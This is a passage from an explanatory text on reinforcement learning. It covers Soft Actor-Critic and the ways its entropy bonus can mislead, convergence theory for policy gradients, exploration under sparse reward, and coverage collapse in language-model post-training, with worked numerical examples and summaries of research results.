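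4. Adjust the policy network, or actor, to increase min(Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a)) − α ln π(a | s).
5. Adjust α.

SAC can reuse old data because each stored step records only how the environment responded to one action. SAC computes the target using a next action sampled from the current policy, so a step collected by a much older policy still helps estimate the current policy's values. PPO's advantage estimates instead add up rewards that depend on the old policy's later actions.

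The critics bootstrap, meaning they learn from targets based on their own predictions, which can make training unstable. SAC therefore computes the targets with slowly updated copies of the two critics, whose weights move 0.5% of the way towards the current ones at each update. It uses the smaller of the two copies' predictions to counteract overestimation, to which critics are prone.

The actor outputs a mean and a spread for each motor, adds random noise of that spread to the mean, and squashes the result into the range from −1 to 1. The action is a smooth function of the actor's weights, and the predicted value is a smooth function of the action, so SAC can follow the slope of the value back through the action to the weights. PPO only makes the actions it has tried more or less likely, without using the slope of its critic in this way.

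The last step compares the policy's average entropy with a target, raising α if the entropy is too low and lowering it if too high. The usual target is −1 per action dimension, which is the entropy of choosing uniformly from about 18% of a motor's range. Because the target applies to the average over states, the policy can be precise in some states and more random in others. If the task needs finer control than the target allows on average, the tuning keeps α above zero and the policy stays too random.

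Using SAC, a small four-legged robot learned to walk in about two hours, or 160,000 steps, without simulation. A three-fingered robotic hand learned to turn a valve in 3 hours, compared with 7.4 hours for PPO in earlier work. On simulated benchmarks with five random seeds, SAC did about as well as the other methods on easy tasks and much better on hard ones.

These benchmark scores come from a policy modified after training. SAC's users usually remove the noise and take the mean action, which tends to give a higher return. Haarnoja and colleagues note that the mean action is not necessarily the best one for the return, since the training objective also included entropy.

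### The soft policy iteration theorem

SAC approximates soft policy iteration, which alternates two steps. The first computes the exact soft Q-function of the current policy. The second replaces that policy with the one from a chosen set, such as Gaussian policies, that is closest in every state, measured by KL divergence, to the distribution proportional to exp(Q/α). With finitely many actions, soft policy iteration provably converges to the policy with the highest soft value in that set.

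The proof resembles the one for ordinary policy iteration. The old policy is still available in the second step, so the new one must match the target at least as well. Using the new policy for one time step and the old one afterwards is therefore at least as good as using the old one throughout. Repeating this argument for each later time step shows that the new policy is at least as good overall. So the soft values never fall, and since they are bounded, they converge. At the limit, no available policy gives a further improvement.

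SAC meets few of these conditions. It takes one gradient step on the critics and one on the actor, without completing either calculation. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so it may be unable to find the best match in all of them at once. The theorem also requires finitely many actions to keep the entropy bounded, but SAC is mainly used for robots with continuous actions.

Even if every condition holds, the theorem is about reward plus entropy. With finitely many actions, total discounted entropy lies between 0 and ln|A|/(1 − γ), where |A| is the number of actions. The expected return of the best policy for the combined objective is therefore at most α ln|A|/(1 − γ) below the ordinary optimum. With four actions and γ = 0.9, keeping this bound below 0.01 requires an α of about 0.0007. No such bound applies to continuous actions, because the entropy of a precise policy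 can be arbitrarily negative.

### Proofs for actor-critic methods with entropy

Later work tried to prove convergence for algorithms closer to SAC. In *Global Optimality and Finite Sample Analysis of Softmax Off-Policy Actor Critic*, Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2021) note that the guarantee for soft policy iteration does not carry over to SAC, and describe SAC's convergence at a fixed temperature as an open problem. They analyse a version that uses tables instead of networks and lowers the temperature towards zero. Like SAC, it updates the actor in states that another policy visited, without correcting for the difference, so its updates do not follow the true policy gradient. They prove that it approaches stationary points. Their proof that it approaches an optimal policy assumes that the smallest action probability doesn't shrink too fast, and they leave open whether this is true.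 They fully prove global optimality for a version that replaces the entropy bonus with a stronger penalty, which grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero.

*Refined Analysis of Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic* (Labbi, Mangold and colleagues, 2026) gives the fastest rate so far for a learned critic. Its method also uses tables, but it learns from states that its own policy visits, with no replay buffer. The method reaches the global optimum of reward plus entropy, and halving the remaining gap takes roughly twice as many samples, compared with 32 times as many under an earlier bound for the same problem. The result depends on updating the critic many times between actor updates. If the critic is exact, the noise in the actor's updates vanishes as the policy approaches the optimum, and the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy.

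These rates have very large constants. The proof uses a lower bound on every action's probability, and the slope it guarantees for a given gap to the best value is proportional to that bound. In a problem with nine states, four actions, γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and equally likely starting states, the bound is about 10^(−66,000). Actual training may be far faster, but lowering α to bring the two optima closer together makes the guarantee even weaker.

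For continuous actions, *Convergence of an actor-critic gradient flow for entropy regularised MDPs* (2025) proves exponential convergence to the entropy-regularised optimum if the critic learns much faster than the actor. The proof treats training as a smooth flow in time, without the sampling noise of a real run. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) studies tabular methods in which the actor and the critic can have different temperatures. Its error bound includes a mismatch term that remains however long training runs, unless the temperatures are equal. Labbi and colleagues still describe SAC as poorly understood in theory.

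### A small problem in which entropy favours the worse state

None of these proofs changes the objective. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) ask whether the policy that maximizes this objective is a good one, and they start with a problem that has two decisions.

Both decisions are numbers between −1 and 1. In the first, a negative number leads to a good state and any other number to a bad one. In the good state, the tenth of the actions between −0.1 and 0.1 pays +1, and the rest pay −20. In the bad state every action pays −1. The episode then ends. The optimal policy goes to the good state, chooses an action near 0 and earns 1. (The original has a discount factor of 0.99, which makes little difference and is left out here.)

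The soft value of each state is α times the logarithm of the integral of exp(reward/α) over the actions. At α = 1, the safe actions in the good state span a width of 0.2 and contribute 0.2e to the integral, while the others contribute almost nothing because e^(−20) is tiny. In the bad state, the actions across the full width of 2 contribute 2/e.

- Good state: ln(0.2e) ≈ −0.61
- Bad state: ln(2/e) ≈ −0.31

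The bad state has the higher soft value because a policy can act completely at random there without reducing its reward any further, and at this temperature the entropy bonus outweighs the 2 points of lost reward.

For other temperatures, the good state's value is very nearly 1 + α ln 0.2 and the bad state's is −1 + α ln 2. The good state wins if 2 > α ln 10, which means that α must be below 2/ln 10 ≈ 0.87. The best policy for the combined objective still visits both states, in proportion to exp(V/α):

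| α | Soft value, good state | Soft value, bad state | Chance of choosing the good state | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.22 | 0.39 | 21% | −0.57 |
| 1 | −0.61 | −0.31 | 42% | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.65 | 85% | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | −0.86 | over 99.9% | 1.00 |

SAC does worse than the second row in practice because its actor outputs a single bell curve, which can't easily split its probability between two halves of the range. When Zhang and colleagues trained SAC at α = 1, the curve settled in the middle of the wrong half, and almost every episode ended with −1. Taking the mean action after training doesn't help, since the mean is in the wrong half too. PPO learned to go to the good state.

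A low temperature reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. If the bad state gave a reward of 0.6 instead of −1, it would have the higher soft value even at α = 0.2. In general, the bad state has the higher soft value if its reward exceeds 1 − α ln 10, so the mistake loses less than α ln 10, or about 2.3α, in reward. The 10 comes from one action in ten being safe. If a robot had to set six motors, each to within a tenth of its range, one action in a million would be safe and the mistake could lose up to 13.8α. The more precise the required action, the more reward the policy can lose by avoiding it.

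### Temperature and reward scale

Doubling every reward in this problem has the same effect on the policy as halving α. At α = 1, the good state's soft value becomes 2 + ln 0.2 ≈ 0.39 and the bad state's becomes −2 + ln 2 ≈ −1.31, so the good state now has the higher soft value. Doubling doesn't change the optimal policy for the reward alone, but at a fixed temperature it changes the policy SAC aims for. Potential shaping changes neither policy, because it shifts the soft Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, and the shift cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

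Haarnoja and colleagues observed the effect of reward scale on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. With small rewards, the policy stayed almost uniformly random and barely used the reward. With large rewards, it learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and got stuck at a poor solution. Reward scale was the only setting they had to tune for each task in the original version of SAC.

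This was the reason for automatic temperature tuning. It replaces the fixed weight on entropy with a constraint, so that the ideal result is the policy with the highest return among those with enough average entropy. Doubling the rewards doubles the appropriate α and leaves this policy unchanged. However, the designer still chooses how much entropy to require, and the best policy under that constraint can have a lower return than the true optimum.

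### How far the two optima can differ

Zhang and colleagues prove that a trap similar to the one in the two-decision problem can be added to any problem with continuous actions. They choose any state s and insert an intermediate state between s and each state that can follow it. In each intermediate state, one range of actions leads to the original next state and another leads to a dead end.

If the ranges have widths w₁ and w₂ and soft Q-values Q₁ and Q₂, the intermediate state's soft value is α ln(w₁ exp(Q₁/α) + w₂ exp(Q₂/α)). The trap's designer can give this any value by choosing the widths and the reward at the dead end. A policy π is optimal for the combined objective at s if the soft Q-values there equal α ln π(a | s) plus a constant. The inserted states can therefore make any policy at s SAC's target without changing its target in the other original states. With a suitable reward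 for moving on to the original next state, the ordinary optimal policy doesn't change either.

Applying this to every state makes the best policy for reward plus entropy earn as little as the worst policy in the original problem, while the true optimum still earns as much as before. Longer training or better exploration would not help, because the fault is in the objective.

The theorem shows that such traps can exist, but experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary tasks contain them. Whoever constructs the example fits the inserted states to a known temperature and can give them action ranges of any width, whereas a real robot has the same motors in every state.

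### Where SAC loses to PPO, and where it wins

Zhang and colleagues compared SAC at α = 0.2 with PPO on six simulated tasks, using five random seeds. SAC did worse than PPO on three tasks that need precise control: steering a fast vehicle along a curved track, flying a four-rotor drone along a path, and making a four-legged robot walk. SAC learned quickly with a simplified model of the drone, but always failed with a realistic one.

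To test whether entropy was to blame, the researchers trained another critic on SAC's data, without the bonus in its targets. They compared the critics at a moment when the vehicle was about to leave the track. The critic without the bonus gave high values only to a small region of actions that combined braking with steering back, and PPO had learned an action in that region. The soft critic gave high values to a broad region of actions that took the vehicle further off course, because the policy was very random in the states that followed.

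SAC did much better than PPO on the other three tasks. In Obstacle2D, an agent has to get past a wall to reach a goal directly behind it. Moving towards the wall earns an immediate reward, so PPO settled in front of it. Its spread of actions shrank until it no longer tried going around. SAC's bonus kept the spread wide enough to find the ends of the wall. In Acrobot, a two-part arm has to swing upright and stay there. PPO swung the arm up but kept letting it fall, while SAC learned to balance it. In Hopper, SAC made a one-legged robot lean forward, which had a low value at that stage of training but later led to faster hopping.

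SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, so this comparison alone can't isolate its effect. A third method, SAC-AdaEnt, provides a more direct test. It trains critics with and without the bonus and compares their values for a sample of actions in each state. If the two disagree strongly, the actor uses the values without the bonus. The table gives the average scores and standard deviations, where higher is better:

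| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic α | −1552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3285 ± 958 |

The adaptive version improved results on both difficult tasks and kept most of the score on Hopper. The quadrotor result is more convincing because the vehicle scores overlap heavily. Automatically tuning the temperature α helped with the vehicle but made results on the quadrotor worse, and it did not beat PPO on any of the three precise tasks. The same temperature applies to every state, so it cannot be low only where precision matters. Zhang and colleagues present the adaptive method as a test of their explanation rather than as a practical algorithm, because comparing the critics properly is unrealistic when actions have many dimensions.

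### Entropy and the end of an episode

The bonus causes another problem in tasks that can end early, because the robot stops receiving it when the episode ends. In the grid from the first section, suppose α = 0.1 and the robot wanders forever, choosing evenly among the moves that do not end the episode. It always has at least three such moves, so it collects a bonus of at least 0.1 × ln 3 ≈ 0.11 per step. After discounting, the total is at least about 1.10, which is more than the 0.6561 it would get by walking straight to the goal.

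Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, trained SAC on a similar problem, a chain of five positions. Each step gives a reward of −0.05 until the agent reaches the end, so the best policy goes there directly. At α = 0.2, acting at random adds an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step, which raises the total to about +0.09. With a fixed α, SAC made almost no progress. With automatic tuning, it solved the task only after the bonus had shrunk.

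The same thing happened on a more realistic task, in which a two-legged robot earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. Partway through training, SAC's robot did the splits and stayed there, making no progress but avoiding a fall and collecting the entropy bonus until the time limit. The behaviour persisted long after tuning had made the bonus very small. If the entropy is negative, as the usual target requires, each extra step instead carries a penalty, which makes ending the episode early more attractive than the designer intended.

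Yu and colleagues removed the bonus from the critics' targets but kept it in the actor's update. Training then still rewards the policy for being random in the current state, but not for reaching states where it can be random later. This version solved the chain and consistently did best on the walking tasks.

### The case for entropy

SAC's designers had good reasons to add an entropy bonus, most obviously to encourage exploration. A policy that becomes deterministic too early stops discovering better actions, as PPO did in front of the wall. With the bonus, two actions that look equally good get equal probability, so the policy keeps trying both.

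Entropy can also make the objective easier to optimize, even when exploration isn't the difficulty. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed et al., 2018) tested this on a five-by-five grid with a large reward in one corner and a smaller one in another. It used the exact policy gradient, which removed both sampling noise and the need to explore. Without an entropy bonus, about a quarter of the randomly initialized policies still ended up at the smaller reward, where the gradient was close to zero. With a bonus that faded during training, none did. The bonus supplied a gradient where the return alone was nearly flat, and because it faded, the final objective was the original reward.

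The benefit of randomness depends on the task. On two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker, more random policies could be trained with learning rates ten times as high and ended with two to eight times the reward of the least random ones. On a third, HalfCheetah, the final rewards were similar. These experiments set the randomness directly instead of adding a bonus for it to the reward, and Ahmed and colleagues caution against drawing fine distinctions from their data.

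The third argument is that training with noise in its own actions makes a policy more robust, because it has to learn to recover from small errors. The four-legged robot that learned to walk in two hours trained only on flat ground, yet it could also climb a slope, push through wooden blocks and walk down steps. Haarnoja and colleagues credit entropy maximisation, but they report no comparison with a robot trained without it. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, policies trained without the entropy bonus in the critics were about as robust as SAC's, and sometimes more so. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the current action random, which does not require rewarding the policy for reaching states where it can be random later.

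## Why can learning stall when the best behaviour is rarely tried?

SAC's entropy bonus keeps a policy trying different actions in each state. This helps when better behaviour is one or two unusual actions away, but often it takes many more. Suppose a task has 20 steps, with two actions to choose from at each. The right action leads to the next step, the wrong one ends the episode with no reward, and completing all 20 steps gives a reward of 1. A policy that chooses at random completes the task about once in a million episodes (2²⁰ = 1,048,576).

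Until then, every episode returns 0. The policy gradient estimate multiplies each episode's return by a direction, so it is also 0. An episode that fails at the last step therefore contributes no more to learning than one that fails at the first. A critic trained on these episodes learns to predict 0 everywhere, so it can't guide the policy either.

Learning would be slow even if the exact gradient were known. Suppose the choice at each step has its own parameter, the log-odds of the right action. The gradient for each parameter is the chance of completing the chain times the chance of choosing wrongly at that step, or about one in two million at the start. With a learning rate of 1, the policy needs roughly 240,000 updates to choose correctly 90% of the time at every step. The expected return is below 0.01 until about the last 200 updates, so the training curve would look flat and then jump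 suddenly.

### Why random noise is not enough

A policy that chooses each action independently at random is unlikely to complete a long correct sequence, because the probability of doing so is the product of many small probabilities. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) contrasts such random choice with deep exploration, in which the agent considers what an action will let it learn several steps later.

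Their example is a dive through an N-by-N grid. The diver starts in the top left corner and sinks one row per step, moving left or right each time. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either treasure worth +1 or a bomb worth −1, with equal probability. Each move to the right along the diagonal gives a reward of −0.01/N. In each square, the diver also doesn't know which of the two actions means "right".

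The diver can solve this by going right wherever the correct action is known and guessing elsewhere. Each episode reveals the way right from at least one more square on the diagonal, so the diver opens the chest within N episodes. Choosing at random takes about 2^N episodes, which is about 10¹⁵ for N = 50. Adding noise to the action that currently looks best is no better, because the small penalty for moving right makes left look best. An agent that explores only for immediate information never opens the chest. Once it knows what both actions do in the first square, going right again brings a penalty and no new information until much later.

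The noisy methods that Osband and colleagues describe include one that picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/η), which is the form of SAC's ideal policy. SAC's bonus does take later states into account, but only how random the policy can be in them. The diver can act just as randomly on the left side of the grid as on the right, so the bonus doesn't favour heading for the chest.

Two other methods, which standard PPO and SAC don't use, do explore deeply here. An optimistic agent assumes that the chest holds treasure until it has seen otherwise, and reaches it within N episodes. A randomised agent draws one plausible value function before each episode and acts on it until the episode ends. About half of the draws put treasure in the chest, and the agent then heads for it at every step, so it is expected to learn the best policy within 2N episodes. Osband and colleagues prove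 an efficiency bound for a version of the randomised method that stores values in a table, and test other versions that use neural networks.

### Reward can rise while the best action fades

Sparse reward is one cause of a stall, but learning can also slow down when every action gives some reward, the gradient is exact and there is only one decision to make.

Suppose three actions have rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and the policy currently chooses them with probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The expected reward is 0.66. In a softmax policy, each action has a parameter θ, and its probability is exp(θ) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all actions. The gradient for an action's parameter is then its probability times its advantage, as Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, derive. One update with a learning rate of 1 gives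 the following:

| Reward | Probability | Advantage | Gradient | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | +0.34 | +0.034 | 0.098 |
| 0.8 | 0.700 | +0.14 | +0.098 | 0.735 |
| 0 | 0.200 | −0.66 | −0.132 | 0.167 |

The expected reward rises to 0.686, but the best action becomes less likely. It has the largest advantage, but the policy rarely chooses it, so its parameter rises only about a third as much as the second-best action's. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the increase in the second-best action's probability makes both of the other actions less likely.

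The best action's probability falls for eleven updates, to just under 0.09, and then recovers. By then the policy rarely chooses the worst action, so the average reward has risen close to 0.8 and the second-best action has little advantage over that average. Mei and colleagues prove that, for three actions, the decline must end by the time the ratio of the best action's probability to the worst's reaches (r₂ − r₃) / [2(r₁ − r₂)], where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards in descending order. Here that threshold is 2. If the second-best action's reward were 0.99, the threshold would be 49.5, and the decline could last far longer.

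### Convergence in the end, and how long it can take

For a softmax policy stored in a table, Agarwal and colleagues proved in 2019 that exact policy gradient converges to an optimal policy if training gives every state some chance of being the starting state. The best action therefore recovers eventually, even if its probability becomes very small. The theorem requires a small learning rate. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) gives the limit as (1 − γ)³/8, which is one eight-millionth at γ = 0.99. The theorem doesn't bound how long convergence takes.

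Mei and colleagues added a bound on the rate of convergence. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that the suboptimality after t updates is at most 5/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best action ever has during training. In the example above, c is about 0.09 and the bound is about 620/t, so it guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 after 62,000 updates. If the best action's probability had dipped to one in a million, the bound would guarantee that gap only after 5 × 10¹⁴ updates. The actual time may be much shorter, but Mei and colleagues also proved that plain policy gradient can't converge faster than on the order of 1/t. An entropy bonus makes convergence exponentially fast, but towards the policy that maximises reward plus entropy.

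A policy that starts out choosing evenly among K actions is safe in a one-decision problem, because the best action's probability never falls below 1/K. This protection disappears when there are many states. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a problem with at most three actions per state, in which training starts from a uniform policy, every state is equally likely as a starting point, and the gradients are exact. With learning rate η and |S| states, bringing the average suboptimality down to 0.07 still takes at least

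(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

updates, where c₁ and c₂ are fixed constants. The exponent itself grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter.

The problem is a chain of key states, each with many helper states attached. Learning at each key state is delayed until earlier ones have been learned. The number of updates it takes is at least about the number needed two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if the first two key states each need a million updates, the third needs at least a billion, the fifth about 3 × 10¹³ and the seventh about 2 × 10²⁰. This is a worst case, and ordinary problems may be nothing like it. But it shows that an algorithm can be proven to converge eventually and still make no useful progress in a training run of practical length.

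Natural policy gradient, a relative of TRPO and PPO, avoids this delay when the advantages are exact. With a softmax table, it changes each parameter in proportion to the advantage, without multiplying by the probability. In the three-action example, the best action's parameter then increases the most. The number of updates this method needs doesn't depend on the number of states. Li and colleagues suggest this helps explain why PPO works better in practice than plain policy gradient. The connection is loose, since PPO's first update on each batch is an ordinary policy gradient step. A learner working from samples also has to try an action before it can estimate that action's advantage, so exploration remains difficult.

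### Coverage collapse

Training a language model usually begins from a base model rather than a uniform policy. The base model has already learned from large amounts of text and may produce a good answer fairly often. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) proved that this head start may not last through training.

They measure the head start by coverage, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of an optimal response. With a single prompt, a coverage of 6 means that one response in six is optimal. Their theorem concerns one prompt, a finite list of possible responses, rewards no greater than 1 and a softmax policy with a separate parameter for each response. Training uses exact gradients and any learning rate up to 1/5. For every target suboptimality ε up to 1/64, there is a reward function and a base model with a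 coverage of 6 or better for which the policy's coverage worsens during training to

exp(Θ(1/√ε))

before the policy gets within ε of the optimum and stays there. The symbol Θ hides constant factors. The number of updates is at least of the order of this worst coverage divided by the learning rate and by √ε. If the hidden constant in the exponent were 1, a target of 0.01 would mean a coverage of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and a target of 0.0025 would mean e²⁰, or about 500 million.

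Expected reward rises throughout, as in the three-action example. Good but imperfect responses take probability from the best one, and by the time their reward no longer exceeds the average, the best one is so rare that its gradient is almost zero. Drawing 26 responses from the base model and keeping the one with the highest reward would do better without any training, giving an optimal response with a probability of 99%.

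Developers often add a KL-divergence penalty for moving away from the base model, partly hoping to preserve its existing abilities. The theorem holds however strong this penalty is. A strong penalty keeps the policy too close to the base model ever to become nearly optimal, while a weak one allows both the improvement and the collapse.

In the three-action example, suppose the starting policy is the base model. The weight on the KL divergence must be at most about 0.041 for the best policy under the penalty to come within 0.01 of the optimum. At that weight, a policy that always takes the second-best action incurs a penalty of 0.041 × ln(1/0.7), or about 0.015, while its expected reward rises from 0.66 to 0.8. A weight this small therefore does little to discourage the policy from dropping the best action entirely. KL divergence in this direction heavily penalises actions that the base model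 almost never took, but only lightly penalises abandoning one that it took a tenth of the time. The penalty does eventually push the best action's probability back up, but in the construction by Huang and colleagues, the push becomes significant only after coverage has worsened exponentially.

### Resetting the reference

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to keep the penalty strong but measure it from the most recent policy, updating this reference after each round of training. As in the version of PPO with a KL penalty, the best policy for a round rescales each response's current probability by an exponential factor, here exp(ηr), where r is the response's reward and 1/η is the weight of the penalty. The probability of the response with the highest reward therefore always increases.

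With η = 1, the first round changes the probabilities in the three-action example from 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 to about 0.13, 0.77 and 0.10. These changes are small, but the best action becomes more likely. After 25 rounds the policy is within 0.01 of the optimum, although the penalty in each round is about 25 times stronger than a fixed penalty could be while still getting that close.

If every round is solved exactly, the suboptimality after t rounds is at most ln(C)/(ηt), which grows only logarithmically with the base model's coverage C. Real training solves each round approximately, and the errors accumulate. The theorem covers approximate solutions if the KL divergence between the trained policy and the round's ideal one stays below 1/(64 C T² ln(eT)), where T is the total number of rounds. For a coverage of 6, η = 1 and a target suboptimality of 0.01, this requires 249 rounds, each solved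 to within a KL divergence of about 6 × 10⁻⁹. Under this condition, on at least 80% of prompts, the chance of an optimal response never falls below half its value in the base model.

Huang and colleagues then show that gradient ascent can meet this tolerance with a number of updates and samples that grows only polynomially, as the base model's coverage times 1/ε³, up to logarithms. Their algorithm resembles PPO with a KL penalty in place of clipping. The proof relies on a much simpler model than a real network:

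- The policy is a softmax over a weighted sum of fixed features, and training adjusts only the weights.
- The reward is a weighted sum of the same features.
- Each complete response counts as a single action, so the theory leaves out token-by-token generation and tasks with several rounds of interaction.

A second result covers clipping and more general policies, but it assumes that the optimiser nearly solves each round, without showing how. Both results require the penalty. PPO also compares the new policy with a recent copy, but clipping alone doesn't keep the two close. Common practice also differs from the theory in that many training runs take only one to four gradient steps before collecting new data, and several omit the penalty. The theorem is a reason to try resets with a strong penalty, but its guarantee doesn't cover the runs that already use them.

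### Problems that a language model almost never solves

Language models face both difficulties in this section, because the reward arrives only at the end and the policy may rarely produce the right behaviour. With GRPO, a group of attempts gives no gradient when they all fail, which is common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with four billion parameters, on a standard set of mathematics problems. It solved fewer than half of them, even with 32 attempts at each.

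To study the hardest cases, they collected problems on which the model had failed 128 times in a row, then tried the usual remedies. An entropy bonus did not help the model solve more problems, and the randomness of its output grew out of control. Raising the upper clipping limit, so that rare successes could have more influence, had much the same effect. Rewarding the model for solving a problem at least once in several attempts made results worse, because this objective also depends on some initial successes.

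Adding easier problems, in the hope that skills would transfer, slowed progress on the hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, a tendency of policy gradient methods to keep improving where they already earn reward, which hinders learning on everything else that shares the same parameters. In a test with two problems, the model learned the hard one much more slowly when an unrelated easy one was added than when it trained on the hard one alone.

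Their method, privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), gives the model the opening of a human-written solution and asks it to continue. The researchers choose the shortest opening from which the original model succeeds at least once. In the 20-step chain, this is like starting an episode at step 16, where only five choices remain and random play succeeds once in 32 attempts. Half of the hard training prompts include the opening, and the model never trains to imitate it.

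The table shows the percentage of hard training problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16:

| Training data | One attempt | Sixteen attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.6 | 7.4 |
| Hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 |
| Hard problems, with hints | 15.5 | 42.5 |
| Hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2 | 25.1 |
| The same mixture, with hints | 14.0 | 36.4 |
| Imitation of full human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 |

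All the results are for problems without hints, so the model had learned something it could use unaided. Qu and colleagues think this works because the model often goes back over earlier steps and so practises the part of the solution that the hint supplied. When they told it not to repeat or paraphrase the hint, it did better on problems with hints and worse on those without.

The second row also shows that the hard problems were not quite impossible, since ordinary reinforcement learning on them alone raised the sixteen-attempt score from 7% to 33%. The gains from hints carried over to new problems. On a 2025 competition set from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, adding hints to the mixture with 1,000 easy problems raised the sixteen-attempt score from 60% to 70%.

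### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen the base model?

If training can only reinforce what a language model already does, it may never teach the model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Testing with a large k therefore shows which solutions a model can produce, even if it rarely does.

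Across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models scored higher than the base models at k = 1, but the base models overtook them at larger k. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. In another run, training raised the one-attempt score on the training problems from 26% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. Six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results. A weak KL penalty towards the base model left the one-attempt score about the same and made pass@128 much worse, which fits the theorem that such a penalty doesn't protect coverage.

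A base model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, but when Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, they found at least one valid solution for most of the problems. In a set of school-level problems, they found one for 24 of the 25 that the base model had solved. Programming tests are also almost impossible to pass by luck.

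The loss of coverage in these experiments can't be exactly the collapse that Huang and colleagues describe, because their theorem requires responses of intermediate value, which crowd out the best one. When answers score only 1 or 0, the expected reward on a problem is the chance of solving it, so exact gradient ascent on that problem alone could not lower that chance. The loss must come from sampling noise or from interference between problems that share parameters, as in the POPE experiments. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces it to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Coverage can fall most on these problems, since the model has none to lose on problems it never solves.

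Mingjie Liu and colleagues replied to the pessimistic view in 2025 with ProRL, which trains for much longer and periodically resets the reference model. They reported that prolonged training does extend the set of problems the model can solve, especially when the starting model is weak. Huang and colleagues note that ProRL introduced the resets because the penalty for diverging from a fixed reference model had come to dominate the objective and slow the updates.

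Newer comparisons have not settled the question. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models, including the second version of ProRL, with the models they started from. The gains came mostly from finishing within the token limit or answering more reliably. Solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and 3.5% of these held up when resampled or read. All 20 starting models could already produce long chains of reasoning. Nearly all of the training was in mathematics, so the physics results are weak evidence of what training on physics might achieve.

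*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) also finds that a small change produced most of a large gain. In its experiment, the base model wrote each solution, but the trained model's preferred token was substituted wherever the two models' top choices differed, about 4% of the text. This recovered 90.5% of the improvement and gave a higher pass@256 than the trained model. The trained model had apparently learned a few valuable decisions and lost useful variety everywhere else.

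The clearest recent counterexample comes from a different task, writing formal specifications for computer programs. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a trained model with 27 billion parameters solved more problems than its starting model at every number of attempts per problem (k) up to 256. At k = 256, it had solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 85.7% for the starting model, and had missed only one problem that the starting model solved, while solving 33 that the starting model missed. The starting model might still catch up with many more attempts, since the lead shrank from 13.0 to 10.6 percentage points between k = 128 and k = 256, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve.

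Failing in k attempts doesn't prove that a model is incapable of something, however large k is. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. It is more useful to ask how rare a success can be before training fails to find it, which depends partly on the reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that training can teach behaviour with negligible probability in the base model if the reward is correct and gives enough feedback along the way.

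Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured the limit directly for a reward that arrives only at the end. They trained small language models from scratch on a puzzle game in which a familiar tool usually works, but the player should switch to another after it fails twice. They controlled how rare the switch was by editing the training games. They then applied GRPO, having used the base model to predict how many groups of attempts would include at least one that switched and won.

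The chance that a run learned to switch was one in ten when the expected number of such groups was 10, one in two at about 35, and nine in ten at 80. Most runs learned to switch for all nine test rules or for none. A successful run could switch even on a rule for which the second tool had never been tried in that run. In failed runs, training kept rewarding the familiar tool, which cut the base model's small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half.

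The number of groups mattered more than the number of attempts. With the same 102,400 attempts, nine out of ten runs succeeded with groups of 4, but only one in ten did with groups of 256, since a second success in the same group adds little. The models had at most 85 million parameters, and changing the learning rate, optimiser or model size shifted the threshold, so the threshold is unlikely to be 35 for a large model.

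In the same experiments, a switch that appeared in one of every 232 relevant decisions looked impossible to learn, because all 90 runs with a switch that rare or rarer failed. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then gave 20 runs four or eight times the budget, and 15 of them learned it. They estimate that a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original budget to have an even chance of being learned.

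## What goes wrong when neural networks learn from their own estimates?

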